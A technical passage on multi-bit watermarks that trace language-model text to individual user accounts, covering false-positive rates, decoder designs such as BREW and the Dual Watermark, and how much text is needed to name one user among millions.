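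Suppose that one text in 1,000 is so repetitive that every key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, and that other texts never match any key. Averaged over all texts, p is one in a million. With a million users, only 0.1% of texts would match anybody, whereas the formula for independent keys would give a global rate of 63%. Each matching text would match about 1,000 users at once. A provider that looked only at the best match would see a single name and miss the other matches, which suggest a false positive.

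Account numbers that share digits have correlated scores. Under position allocation, customers 10 and 11 differ only in the last of their four digits, so every vote on the first three counts equally for both. For such designs, it is better to calculate directly how high the best score tends to be on unmarked text. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a watermark that gives each bit its own block of tokens. In the simplest version, the best total is the sum of the winning side's lead in every block, so the detector can find it without listing all possible messages. It names a user only if that total passes one global threshold. The scores of unmarked text don't depend on the language model's probabilities, so the provider can set the threshold without running the model.

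### Why a very small p needs checking

A false positive rate (p) of 10⁻¹⁵ is too low to confirm by counting errors. *TANGO* (2026), which presents a watermark for models that do not write strictly from left to right, reports a detector that flagged none of 500 unmarked texts. With 95% confidence, that result shows only that the false positive rate is below 0.74%. By the same calculation, supporting a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would take nearly four quadrillion texts without a false match.

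Researchers can get more data by scoring each text with many keys. *WeaveMark* used 20 keys per text and obtained nearly 40,000 scores for each text length, though it notes that scores from the same text may be correlated. That was enough to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, which is still far from 10⁻¹⁵. Rates that small have to be calculated from a formula, which can be badly wrong at 10⁻¹⁵ even if it is nearly right at 1%.

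The normal curve behind the z-score can underestimate false positives. Take a 256-token text and green lists that hold a quarter of the vocabulary, so that chance gives 64 green tokens on average. The normal curve puts the chance of 119 or more at about 10⁻¹⁵. The exact binomial calculation, the same kind used for coin tosses, gives about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, more than 80 times as high. A provider with a billion users that relied on the normal curve would expect one false positive per million texts but get more than 80, even if all its other assumptions held. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) also reject the normal curve in *TextSeal*, Meta's variant of Aaronson's rule, because it underestimates how often very high scores occur.

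The other weak point is the assumption that every token is a fresh toss, which fails when a text repeats itself.

### The test on 100,000 Wikipedia texts

Before 2023, researchers had checked false positive rates on only about 500 unmarked texts. Fernandez and colleagues cut 100,000 multilingual Wikipedia texts to 256 tokens and scored each with ten keys, which gave a million results for every combination of method and context width. None of the texts carried a watermark, so a detector set to a given false positive rate should have flagged that share of them.

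The standard z-tests flagged far more, both for green lists and for Aaronson's rule. The gap narrowed with wider contexts, but the z-tests would have become reliable only at widths well above eight, and editing easily damages a watermark with such a wide context.

Repetition was a main cause. The green-list test gave a p-value of 10⁻²¹ to a short article about a genus of insects, which contained a long run of identical formatting tokens. Every repeat had the same colour, so one chance result was counted dozens of times. A provider with a billion users and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ would have named one of them as the source.

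To correct the test, Fernandez and colleagues first replaced the normal curve with exact distributions, the binomial for green lists and the gamma for Aaronson's rule. This reduced the excess false positives but didn't eliminate them. They then skipped every token that the detector had already scored after the same context. With both changes, the observed rates matched the theoretical ones at every context width except zero, where the theoretical rate was still slightly too low.

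A million results are enough to check a false positive rate down to about one in a million. Below that, the justification for the exact tests is mathematical. It relies on the randomness of the key and needs no assumptions about how people write. The detector treats the text as fixed and calculates how likely a randomly drawn key is to fit it. If each combination of context and token is counted only once, the token scores are independent for any text written without knowledge of the key. *ClockMark* (2026) derives an exact guarantee of this kind for a multi-bit watermark, and its test for the presence of a mark does not require knowing the message.

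The repair still matters in newer designs. *ByteMark* (2026) tested human text at a threshold that should flag 2.28% of it. When the detector counted every repeat, it flagged 5.1% of the Chinese texts and 4.0% of the German texts. A provider that counted every repeat would falsely match writers in some languages more often than writers in others.

Even an exact guarantee on the false positive rate is an average over keys. Each customer would have one particular key, and *AutoMark* (2026) points out that a single key's rate can be above the stated one. *DenMark* (2026) tested 100 keys at a nominal rate of 1%. On one model, the average rate was 0.61% and the highest was 0.96%. Every key stayed within the limit, but the worst produced over 50% more false matches than the average. A provider with a single shared key can test it thoroughly and replace it if necessary. It could hardly do the same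 for a million customer keys at the tiny rates they require, and a customer whose key happened to favour common phrases would face more false matches than the rest.

### Decoders that always find someone

A detector with one key per user can reject a text when even the best score is too low. A multi-bit decoder takes the majority vote on each digit, which is always 0 or 1. It therefore produces an account number even for text that a person wrote, unless the designer adds a way to reject such text.

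Error correction can hide false positives. The seven-digit Hamming code used for customer 11 has 16 valid codewords, one for each customer. Each codeword also covers the seven strings that differ from it in one digit, so the code covers 16 × 8 = 128 strings, which is every possible string of seven binary digits. The decoder will therefore convert any seven digits read from a human text into a real customer's number.

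*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for reporting only how well a decoder reads text already known to carry a message. It argues that evaluations should also show whether the decoder can detect that a message is present. *XMark* (2026) notes that some published designs, including the segment method of Qu and colleagues, had no explicit test for unmarked text.

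Counting the tokens that agree with the decoded number is not a fair test, because the decoder chooses that number after seeing the votes. Suppose a human-written text of 20 tokens gives five votes to each of four binary digits. A number chosen in advance would agree with ten tokens on average, but the decoder takes the majority for each digit, so its number agrees with nearly 14 on average. Gloaguen and colleagues ran the published tests on 1,000 human-written news texts and found that those for position allocation and another design, StealthInk, gave too many false positives. The test that Fernandez and colleagues had proposed for Cyclic-Shift, which corrects for the number of candidates, was sound. Gloaguen and colleagues repaired the others by simulating how high the winning totals get by chance, though a million simulations can't establish a false positive rate much below one in a million.

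Another way to set the threshold is to measure human writing directly. The detector in *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) checks how unevenly the votes are distributed before reading the message. With thresholds set on human text for a 1% false positive rate, its two versions flagged 0.90% and 1.20% of 1,000 new human texts. This works well at 1%, but at smaller rates it has the same problem of too few false positives to count.

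A provider can also add bits only to detect errors. With k such bits, a random result passes the check about once in 2^k times, so 20 bits bring the rate to about one in a million. A 30-bit account number would then take up 50 bits of the text's limited capacity. Leaving numbers unassigned also reduces false positives. If a million customers each have one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers, a random number belongs to a customer only once in about 4,300 tries. With 20-bit numbers, almost every random result would match a customer's account.

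### BREW: accepting only the expected codeword

*Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, published in May 2026, examined how often error-correcting decoders accept unmarked text as watermarked and proposed a design called BREW to prevent these false positives. The researchers tested 200-token texts in which they had replaced 10% of the words with synonyms. Their reproduction of Qu and colleagues' method flagged more than 90% of unmarked texts, and position allocation flagged about half. Every threshold that reduced the false positives of Qu and colleagues' method also reduced its correct detections by about the same proportion.

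BREW divides a text into blocks of 31 tokens, each carrying a 31-bit codeword that encodes six bits of message. The code can repair up to seven errors per block. Including the strings that can be repaired, the 64 valid codewords cover 10.6% of all 31-bit strings, so a detector that accepts any valid codeword has a 10.6% chance of a false match in each block. A 200-token text has six complete blocks and a 500-token text has sixteen, so the formula for M users, applied to blocks, gives false positive rates of 49% and 83%. In tests, a naive version of the BREW detector had rates of about 50% and 83%.

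The remedy is to make each block's codeword depend on its position and the secret key as well as on the message. The detector first estimates the message by taking a vote across the blocks. It then computes the codeword each block should contain and accepts only that one. This reduces a random block's chance of matching from 10.6% to 0.17%. In the main result, BREW detected 96.5% of marked texts after the synonym replacement, with a false positive rate of 2%.

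Added or deleted words move the block boundaries, so the detector tries shifting the text by up to five tokens in either direction. That makes eleven attempts per block, each with another chance of a false match. This raises the calculated false-positive rate to about 10% for 200 tokens and 25% for 500. When synonym replacements added tokens to the text, the researchers measured rates of 11% and 26.5%.

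These calculations apply to a detector that already knows which codeword to expect. For a detector that must first work out the message, the paper's upper bound on the false-positive rate is 64 times higher. When one matching block is enough to flag a text, as in the main tests, that bound exceeds 100% and so places no limit on the rate. The measured rates closely match the calculation for a known codeword, which leaves some doubt about how BREW would perform in a real search for an unknown user.

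For 200-token texts with added tokens, requiring two matching blocks cut the false positive rate from 11% to 0.5%, but it also reduced detection from 81.5% to 55%. A follow-up paper, *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), recovers more damaged blocks by giving less weight to uncertain tokens. This may also accept more strings as matches, so its false positive rate needs a separate analysis.

BREW shows that a decoder can reject most human text, but at a much smaller scale than a large provider would need. Six bits distinguish at most 64 users, and longer account numbers would have to be spread over several blocks. Even the stricter rule's false positive rate of 0.5% is 5,000 times the one-in-a-million rate a provider might want before naming a customer.

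## How much text does it take to name one user?

Each token the model chooses freely adds a little evidence about whose key steered the choice. Suppose the green list holds half the vocabulary and the bonus makes 70% of the tokens in Ben's texts green under his key. A green token is then 1.4 times as likely in his texts as in any other text (70% against 50%), and a red one is 0.6 times as likely (30% against 50%). These ratios multiply across tokens, so ten typical tokens, seven green and three red, give a ratio of 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3 to 1, in Ben's favour. After 100 tokens in the same proportion the ratio is about 3,700 to 1, and after 200 it is about 14 million to 1.

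The provider divides the global false positive rate among the candidate users, so the evidence needed to name one grows in proportion to their number. The evidence in Ben's text doubles every eight or nine tokens, so the length of text needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. Going from a thousand users to a million adds about as many tokens as going from a million to a billion.

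### The sample-size formula

A text of average strength is not a safe basis for the calculation, because about half of Ben's texts will have fewer green tokens than the average. Suppose that the provider wants to catch 95% of them. Let γ be the green share in unmarked text, q the green share in Ben's texts, T the number of tokens and z the threshold for the required per-user rate. Two numbers decide whether T is large enough:

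- the detector accepts a match only above γT + z√(Tγ(1 − γ)) green tokens
- 95% of Ben's texts have more than qT − 1.645√(Tq(1 − q)) green tokens

The text is long enough once the second number reaches the first. Solving for T gives

T = [(z√(γ(1 − γ)) + 1.645√(q(1 − q))) / (q − γ)]².

With γ = 0.5, q = 0.7 and a global false positive rate of one in a million, a single shared key gives a z of 4.753 and a T of [(2.377 + 0.754)/0.2]², or 245 tokens. With a million users, the per-user false positive rate falls to 10⁻¹², which raises z to 7.034 and T to [(3.517 + 0.754)/0.2]², or 456 tokens.

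| Candidate users | Tokens needed | Green tokens by chance | Threshold | Average in Ben's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared key) | 245 | 123 | 160 | 172 |
| 1,000 | 352 | 176 | 232 | 246 |
| 1 million | 456 | 228 | 303 | 319 |
| 1 billion | 558 | 279 | 373 | 391 |

Naming one of a million users takes about 340 English words, at roughly three quarters of a word per token, while detecting the watermark alone takes about 185. Each doubling of the number of users adds about ten tokens, slightly more than the eight or nine in the simple argument, because the allowance for unlucky texts grows too. A service with an account for every person alive would need about 590 tokens to name one user.

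These lengths come from the formula, not from an experiment or a published paper. The formula approximates the distribution of green tokens with a normal curve, but with γ at one half, an exact calculation would change the results by a few per cent at most. The other assumptions matter more: each user has a separate key, nobody has edited the text, and T counts only tokens that the detector can score, which excludes repeated phrases. The formula also assumes that the provider adds no second, shared mark, which would compete for the same word choices.

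### Predictable text

Halving the surplus of green tokens, q − γ, roughly quadruples the length of text needed, because the surplus is in the denominator of a squared fraction. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger signals.

| Green share in marked text | Shared key | 1 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 102 | 194 | 238 |
| 70% | 245 | 456 | 558 |
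| 60% | 1,013 | 1,869 | 2,281 |
| 55% | 4,083 | 7,519 | 9,174 |

The first row matches the green share that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured when a small model continued news articles. Code and factual prose have lower green shares and belong further down the table. Suppose half of the tokens in a computer program are forced, such as a closing bracket or a repeated variable name. The key colours these tokens at random, so half of them are green. If 70% of the remaining tokens are green, the overall share is 60%, and the provider needs about 1,900 tokens instead of 456 to name one of a million users.

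The longer program contains more than 900 free choices, about twice the number that was enough when every choice was free. The forced tokens carry no signal but still add random variation, and a detector with only the key and the text cannot identify and exclude them.

The type of text affects the required length more than the number of users does. Going from one shared key to a billion users multiplies the required length by about 2.3, while a drop in the green share from 70% to 60% multiplies it by about four. A provider could therefore identify which of a billion users generated a long essay, but fail to identify which of a thousand generated a short script.

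A provider can adapt to this by putting fewer bits in predictable passages. *DERMARK* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does so for a design that writes the account number one bit at a time, each into its own stretch of text. As the model writes, the sampler uses the word probabilities to calculate how likely the favoured colour is to have a majority in the current stretch. When that likelihood passes a chosen level, the sampler moves on to the next bit. With a bonus of δ = 1 and green and red words equally likely at every step, the paper's inequality requires seven tokens per bit at 90% confidence. Predictable passages require more.

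Lin and colleagues report an average saving of 2.26 tokens per bit, or 20%, over Balance-Marking, an earlier method that uses the same number of tokens for every bit. Their separate results for two small, old models are lower, at about two tokens per bit on OPT-1.3B and one on GPT-2. On the quarter of texts where Balance-Marking did worst, the saving was at least four tokens per bit. For a 20-bit account number, the saving is about 45 tokens on average and at least 80 on those texts. A drawback of Lin and colleagues' method is that its detector needs the model's word probabilities to work out where each stretch ends.

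### An early test with 1,000 simulated users

The simulation by Fernandez and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter chat model, whose texts ranged from 4 to 252 tokens and averaged 149. The table gives the share of texts in which the detector found a mark and identified the right user.

| Global false positive rate | Method | 100 users | 1,000 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Aaronson's rule | 72% | 67% | 62% |
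| 1 in 1,000 | Green lists | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| 1 in a million | Aaronson's rule | 56% | 51% | 46% |
| 1 in a million | Green lists | 64% | 59% | 55% |

The published table stops at 10,000 users, but according to the paper's text, the detector identified the source half of the time among 100,000. The table's column headings look right, because its results match a second experiment in the paper. In that experiment, the same two watermarks reached detection rates of 71% and 76% with one key and a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The table gives 72% and 77% for a service with 100 users and a global false positive rate of one in 1,000, which works out to the same rate per user. The figure in the text is also plausible. Green lists lose four or five percentage points with each tenfold increase in users, so their rate for 100,000 users would be about 50%. For Aaronson's rule it would be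 closer to 41%.

The logarithm predicts this slow decline, but the low starting point has another cause. Even with ten users and a global rate of one in a million, the two methods identified only 61% and 69%, probably because many of the replies were too short or too predictable to pass any strict threshold.

### Later experiments

*StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates a minimum text length for a multi-bit watermark that preserves the model's average word probabilities. At each step, the sampler doubles the probability of some words and rules out others, and the account number determines which words are ruled out. The detector checks for a shortage of those words. In the best case, with all words equally likely, the minimum is 30 tokens for a one-bit message and 42 for a two-bit message, at a 1% false positive rate and a 1% rate of missed marks.

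Repetition raises the minimum amount of text needed. The sampler switches the watermark off when a context recurs, so forbidden words can appear there. According to the formula of Jiang and colleagues, forbidden words make up 12.5% of a text carrying a one-bit message if no contexts recur and 20% if a fifth of them do, compared with 50% of unmarked text. Low entropy has a similar effect, because the sampler cannot fully exclude a very likely word and still preserve its average probability.

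The bound applies only to detecting whether a mark is present, at a false positive rate of 1%, so it doesn't give how much text is needed to name a customer. Jiang and colleagues put 24-bit numbers into 300-token texts and read 92% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, they would recover the complete number from only about 13% of the texts. Longer numbers also made the mark harder to detect. In 200-token texts, the detection rate at 1% false positives was 85% for 24 bits, 75% for 36 bits and 62% for 48 bits.

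Designs from 2026 do better. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) converts each account number into a longer codeword and matches the detector's reading to the nearest entry in a secret codebook. It reports nearly perfect recovery of 16- to 24-bit numbers from 200 tokens, and strong results at 127 tokens for base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. Twenty-four bits cover 16.8 million accounts, so 200 tokens seem too few compared with the 456 in the worked example.

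Much of the difference arises because one figure is a recovery rate, which does not cover unmarked text. If the provider already knows that a text is marked and accepts a 1% chance of a false accusation, the formula gives 317 tokens for a million users instead of 456. With a stronger mark that makes 80% of the tokens green, it gives about 150 tokens for 16.8 million users, in line with the result of Janas and colleagues.

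Users are harder to identify from chatbot answers. Gloaguen and colleagues tested their own design and eight others on replies to requests for explanations, with settings that barely affected text quality. In their design, every token carries evidence about every bit of the account number, and the sampler can favour the bits with the weakest evidence so far. For 32-bit numbers in 500 tokens, it read more than 90% of the bits correctly, compared with about 80% for the best competitor. If errors were independent, 90% accuracy per bit would yield the complete number in only 3% of texts. In replies of 250 to 350 tokens, at the settings that best preserved the model's benchmark scores, the design recovered the complete number from 17.3% of texts, compared with 6.0% for the best competitor.

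The formula's estimate of 558 tokens for a billion users looks optimistic next to these results. It assumes that the detector scores the entire user number at once and that the model has enough freedom to make 70% of its tokens green. Gloaguen and colleagues found that for 16-bit numbers, where checking every candidate was feasible, an older design that did so gave the best balance between recovery and text quality.

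### The extra text that editing costs

Edits dilute the signal in the same way as forced words. If someone replaces a random 10% of the tokens and the context width is four, only about 59% of the positions remain intact, and the green share drops from 70% to about 62%. The formula then gives roughly 1,340 tokens for a million users, almost three times as many as for unedited text.

Gilani and colleagues measured a similar increase in the amount of text needed after editing. They machine-translated random sentences of Llama3-8B texts into French and back. When each sentence had a 30% chance of being translated, they could recover 90.4% of 16-bit numbers from 300 tokens, about the same share as from 100 tokens of unedited text. Recovery was worse for longer numbers at a low watermark strength. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, almost no 32-bit numbers could be read in full after 10% of the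 words were changed, whichever design was used.

### Limits on any design

Better designs can shorten the text, but only up to a point, because a token can carry little information if the model was almost certain to choose it. *QuantileMark* (2026), which proposes a multi-bit watermark, shows that under its own way of dividing the probabilities, a token with probability P carries at most −log₂P bits of information about the message. A token with a 50% probability therefore carries at most one bit. One with a 99% probability carries at most 0.0145 bits, so a provider would need at least 69 such tokens to convey a single bit.

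He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, prove a limit for complete texts. Suppose that a model answers a factual question with exactly the same sentence 90% of the time. A person could write that sentence too, so a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million may flag it for at most one key in a million. It will therefore miss nearly all of the model's identical answers, and its overall detection rate can't be much above 10%. In general, if the watermark leaves the probabilities unchanged, the share of marked texts that the detector misses is at least

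Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0),

where Q(x) is the probability that the model writes the text x, α is the false positive rate, and the sum runs over all possible texts. No choice of keys gets around this limit. A provider can lower it only by changing what the model writes. If it were willing to shift ten percentage points of probability away from the standard answer, the minimum share of misses would fall from about 90% to about 80%.

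The bound also applies to each user's key, with α replaced by the much smaller per-user rate. If every token is a choice between two equally likely words, a text of T tokens has a probability of 1 in 2^T. At a global rate of one in a million and a 95% detection rate, the bound requires at least 20 tokens for a shared key, 40 for a million users and 50 for a billion.

No practical design comes close to 40 tokens, partly because the constructions that reach the bound of He and colleagues plan the complete text at once. A sampler that writes from left to right learns each set of probabilities only when it gets there, and the detector usually never learns them. Gilani and colleagues calculated the most information that a watermark can carry under these conditions without changing the average probabilities. For choices between two equally likely words, the answer depends on the size of the vocabulary:

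- with two words in the vocabulary, a token can carry 1 bit, because the detector knows what the alternatives were
- with three words, it can carry 0.67 bits, because the detector does not know which word was unavailable
- with a very large vocabulary, it can carry 0.2787 bits

At 0.2787 bits per token, a 20-bit account number takes at least 72 tokens. The provider could add 20 check bits so that only about one in a million unmarked texts is wrongly accepted as marked, which raises the minimum to about 144 tokens. The green list in the worked example needs 456 tokens to do the same, so even an ideal design of this kind would shorten the text by only about two thirds.

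Real text does not follow the two-word model exactly. At the theoretical rate, a 16-bit number needs 57 tokens. Gilani and colleagues recovered 59.8% of such numbers from only 50 tokens of news continuations, where the model often had more than two good options for the next token. It would often have fewer options when writing code. The calculation also treats the probabilities at successive tokens as independent, and the capacity under an actual chatbot's probabilities is still unknown.

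*Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact capacity for an intermediate case. Its theoretical model is inspired by diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right. The sampler has access to some of the probabilities within a block of tokens before choosing the words, so it can plan part of the message ahead.

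## Can an identity watermark and a shared watermark work in the same text?

With one key per user, a provider can score a text against every key. If the best score passes the threshold, the text came from the model, and the key that produced that score identifies the account. Alternatively, the provider can add a separate signal for detecting AI text, using a key that all users share.

A separate signal is attractive because identifying a user takes more text than detecting a watermark. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, prove that over a range of lengths, a text can be shown to be machine-made but can't be traced to a user. The range widens with the logarithm of the number of users. They also measured detection and identification on GPT-2, a small older model, using a strong green-list watermark that made 62% of the tokens green, compared with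 25% by chance. Detection was almost certain from about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. The length needed to identify the right user half the time rose from 16 tokens for 256 candidates to 61 for 268 million.

With a separate key for every user, the provider cannot easily detect the watermark in texts too short to identify the user. If the sampling rule preserves the model's probabilities, the texts of all users taken together look exactly like unmarked output, so the detector has to try the keys one by one with a stricter threshold. With a million users, detecting the watermark then takes 456 tokens instead of 245, as many as identifying the user.

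Some designers use the multi-bit mark itself to detect AI text. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) takes this approach and reports an average AUC of about 99.7%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. It summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many marked texts would pass a threshold that only one unmarked text in a million passes.

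### The Dual Watermark

Fu and Russell give each question its own tokens. Their Dual Watermark builds on Aaronson's rule and takes four steps for every new token:

1. The sampler hashes the preceding tokens into a number from 0 to 99.
2. If the number is below 50, the next token will carry the identity mark. Otherwise it will carry the shared mark.
3. The sampler makes the seed from the preceding tokens and one more number, which is the user's account number for the identity mark and 0 for the shared mark.
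4. Aaronson's rule uses the seed to choose the token.

For the ten-token sentence from the green-list example, the hashes might come out like this:

| Token | The | morning | was | cold | and | grey | so | we | stayed | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 72 | 15 | 88 | 31 | 4 | 67 | 93 | 40 | 58 | 22 |
| Mark | shared | identity | shared | identity | identity | shared | shared | identity | shared | identity |

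The detector repeats the hashing to find which tokens belong to which mark. It adds up the scores of the shared tokens once, using 0 as the extra number, and adds up the scores of the identity tokens separately for each user. In a 200-token text with 100 tokens for each mark, each sum would average 100 by chance. If the shared sum is 152 and the identity sums are 97 for Anna, 149 for Ben and 104 for Carla, the text is marked and Ben is the likely source.

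The basic version has no threshold for the identity mark. Once the shared sum passes its threshold, the detector reports the highest-scoring user, however small the lead. Fu and Russell's hybrid version requires both the shared sum and the best identity sum to pass a threshold, and classes the text as unmarked if either fails. A text long enough to show the shared mark but too short to identify Ben is therefore treated as human-written. A provider would do better to apply the two thresholds separately, so that the detector can also report that a text is marked but its user is unknown.

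Editing weakens the Dual Watermark no more than it weakens other designs. Changing a word can switch the tokens after it from one watermark to the other, but the edit would have changed those tokens' seeds anyway. When Fu and Russell inserted or deleted tokens, their method was about as robust as a single combined signal.

### Why the number of users drops out

The detector tests the shared mark with one key on a fixed set of tokens, so there is only one chance of a false positive on an unmarked text, however many customers the service has. With a combined signal, the detector runs one test per customer, and each test adds another chance of a false positive.

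Fu and Russell express this as two upper bounds on the false positive rate. Let τ (tau) be the threshold for the average score per token, T the number of tokens in the text, and T′ the number that carry the shared mark. For the shared mark the bound is

e^(−T′(τ − 1 − τ/e)),

which does not contain M, the number of candidate users. For a combined signal, the same expression with T in place of T′ gives the per-user rate p, which then goes into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^M.

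The shared mark is at a disadvantage because it has fewer tokens, but the disadvantage is small according to these bounds. For a 200-token text, an even split and a threshold of 1.6, the shared mark does better with four or more users.

But the bounds are very loose. At that threshold, they allow a false positive rate of 32% for the 100 shared tokens and 10% for a single user's key on all 200. The exact gamma distribution gives about 1 in 7 million and 1 in 4 trillion, respectively. At these exact rates, a combined signal produces more false positives than the shared mark only above about 600,000 users. Fu and Russell are right that the shared mark's rate doesn't depend on the number of users, but at a strict threshold the benefit requires many more users than their bounds suggest.

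### What the tests showed

Fu and Russell tested the method on Guanaco-7b, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 texts, some marked and some not. They chose the thresholds on 500 of the texts and measured the results on the other 500. They repeated this for eleven mixtures, from no marked texts to only marked texts, and averaged the results. With 1,000 identities and an even split of the tokens, they found:

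| Method | Marked or unmarked judged correctly | Fully correct, including the user | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined signal | 85.7% | 75.4% | 23.1% |
| Half the tokens for identity, the rest unused | 79.4% | 64.6% | 25.0% |
| Dual Watermark | 90.3% | 71.5% | 10.9% |
| Hybrid | 90.6% | 71.8% | 9.2% |

Adding the shared mark more than halved the false positives. But overall accuracy, which includes identifying the right user, fell from 75.4% to 71.8% with the hybrid because only half of the tokens carried the identity mark. The row with unused tokens confirms that the improvement comes from the shared mark, since shortening the identity mark without adding anything made every result worse.

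A second experiment varied the number of identities and measured false positives:

| Identities | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined signal | 17.8% | 23.4% | 23.3% | 26.0% | 25.8% | 28.9% | 29.5% |
| Hybrid | 17.3% | 14.9% | 12.0% | 12.7% | 10.3% | 14.1% | 9.5% |

As the number of users grew, the hybrid's false-positive rate fell unevenly while the combined signal's rose. There is no theoretical reason for false positives to become rarer with more users, and some of the change is probably noise. Both experiments include 1,000 identities, yet the combined signal's rate was 23.1% in one and 28.9% in the other, and the hybrid's was 9.2% and 14.1%.

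The Dual Watermark also works with position allocation, in which tokens are counted as votes on the digits of the account number. In that setting, it cut false positives from 12.0% to 1.8% and raised overall accuracy from 88.3% to 91.0%. Results on specialised text were mixed. On legal questions, the basic Dual Watermark raised false positives from 8.8% to 11.8%, while the hybrid lowered them to 1.0%. Both identified fewer users, and overall accuracy fell from 95.0% to 83.1% with the basic version and 86.3% with the hybrid.

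These rates are too high for accusing anyone because Fu and Russell chose the thresholds that gave the most correct answers. That method treats a false positive as no worse than a missed watermark. When most of the texts in a mixture are marked, the most accurate threshold is low and flags nearly everything, including much of the human writing. A provider that wanted to name customers would fix the false positive rate first, perhaps at one in a million, and accept the resulting missed watermarks.

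### What an even split costs

At a rate of one in a million, the case for splitting the tokens is weaker because, under the green-list formula, each mark still needs the same number of its own tokens. If a mark gets only half of the text, the text has to be twice as long. The table assumes that 70% of marked tokens are green and that the detector should catch 95% of marked texts.

| Design | Tokens to detect the watermark | Tokens to name one of a million users | Tokens to name one of a billion users |
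|---|---|---|---|
| One combined signal | 456 with a million users, 558 with a billion | 456 | 558 |
| Even split | 490 | 912 | 1,116 |
| 30% shared, 70% identity | 817 | 651 | 797 |

If the tokens are split evenly between the two marks, detecting the shared mark takes about 490 tokens, or 370 English words. Identifying one user among a billion takes about 1,120 tokens, or 840 words. In more predictable text, where only 60% of the tokens are green, these tasks take about 2,000 and 4,600 tokens.

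For a service with a billion users, separate shared and identity watermarks need 68 fewer tokens than a combined signal to detect AI-written text, but 558 more to identify the user. Below about ten million users, detection with the combined signal also takes fewer tokens than the 490 required with separate watermarks.

Fu and Russell's results look better than this because they used very lenient thresholds. With 1,000 users and a false positive rate of 10%, the formula gives about 170 tokens for a combined signal and 97 for an even split. At a false positive rate of one in a million, it gives 352 for the combined signal and 490 for the split. Allowing for 1,000 keys tightens a lenient threshold proportionally much more than a strict one.

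Requiring text to pass both tests, as the hybrid does, recovers some of the loss. If unmarked text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each test, it has a one in a million chance of passing both. The identity test can then use a looser threshold, and naming one of a billion users takes about 912 tokens instead of 1,116. The looser threshold is riskier for marked text whose real source is missing from the list of candidates, for example because the provider has deleted the account. Such text passes the shared test, so only the identity test guards against naming an innocent user, and the chance of that error is 1 in 1,000.

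A provider might still want a separate shared mark for reasons unrelated to length. It can test for that mark with a single key and search through its customers only if the test succeeds. If the two marks use different secrets, the provider can also let fact-checkers look for the shared mark without letting them identify anyone.

### Putting both marks into every token

WeaveMark, the design by Park and colleagues that spreads several bits over each token, instead divides the signal by layer. Before choosing each token, the sampler adjusts the probabilities ten times. Each adjustment, or layer, randomly splits the vocabulary into its own two halves and favours one. Normally the account number determines which half. Park and colleagues reserve two of the ten layers for a shared mark. In those layers, the favoured half depends only on the key and the preceding tokens.

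The detector can therefore count matches in those two layers without the account number. WeaveMark builds on BiMark, an older method that has no such layers. BiMark's detector has to treat the majority reading of each digit as correct, which inflates the score of unmarked text. For a false positive rate of 1%, BiMark needs a z-score threshold of 4.54 with 16-bit account numbers and 5.55 with 32-bit ones. WeaveMark's thresholds are 2.24 and 2.33, close to the 2.33 that an ordinary test with one key requires.

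WeaveMark detected marked text with its two reserved layers about as often as BiMark did with all ten, and both methods worked well on texts longer than 50 tokens. Reserving the two layers again made identification less reliable. WeaveMark recovered the complete 32-bit number from 71.2% of 200-token texts, compared with 89.8% when every layer carried the number. BiMark recovered it from 19.4%. Park and colleagues measured detection only at a false positive rate of 1%, so their results do not show how two layers would perform at a rate of one in a million.

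### Spelling an account number with pairs of keys

In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Aloni Cohen, Alexander Hoover and Gabe Schoenbach build an identity watermark from any zero-bit watermark that meets certain conditions, without setting anything aside for the shared mark. They prove that it detects AI text as well as the original watermark does.

The provider creates two secret keys for each binary digit of the account number, one for 0 and one for 1, so four-digit numbers need eight keys. Customer 11, or 1011 in binary, gets the 1-key for the first, third and fourth digits and the 0-key for the second. All customers' keys come from the same eight, but no two customers have the same set of four.

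The sampler generates the text in blocks, each with enough freedom of word choice for the zero-bit detector to detect the watermark from that block alone. For each block, the sampler picks one of the customer's four keys at random and applies the ordinary zero-bit watermark with that key.

The detector runs the ordinary zero-bit test with all eight keys. If any key matches, the text is AI-generated. If one key from every pair matches, the matching keys give the account number. If a digit's block is missing from the text, that digit stays blank, whereas position allocation would have to guess it. The detector would read a wrong digit only if the text happened to match a key the customer never used, which the zero-bit test makes extremely unlikely.

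Every block helps both to show that the text is AI-generated and to identify the user. One surviving block is enough to show that the text is AI-generated, as with the original watermark, and a longer text with blocks for all the digits also identifies the user. The detector identifies a user only in text that it has also recognised as marked.

The shared test becomes slightly less reliable because every extra key adds another chance of a false match. But the number of keys grows with the number of digits, not the number of accounts. A million accounts need 20 digits and 40 keys, so the false positive rate is at most 40 times that of a single key. In the green-list example, raising the threshold to correct for this increases the text needed for detection from 245 tokens to about 300.

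### What the proof assumes

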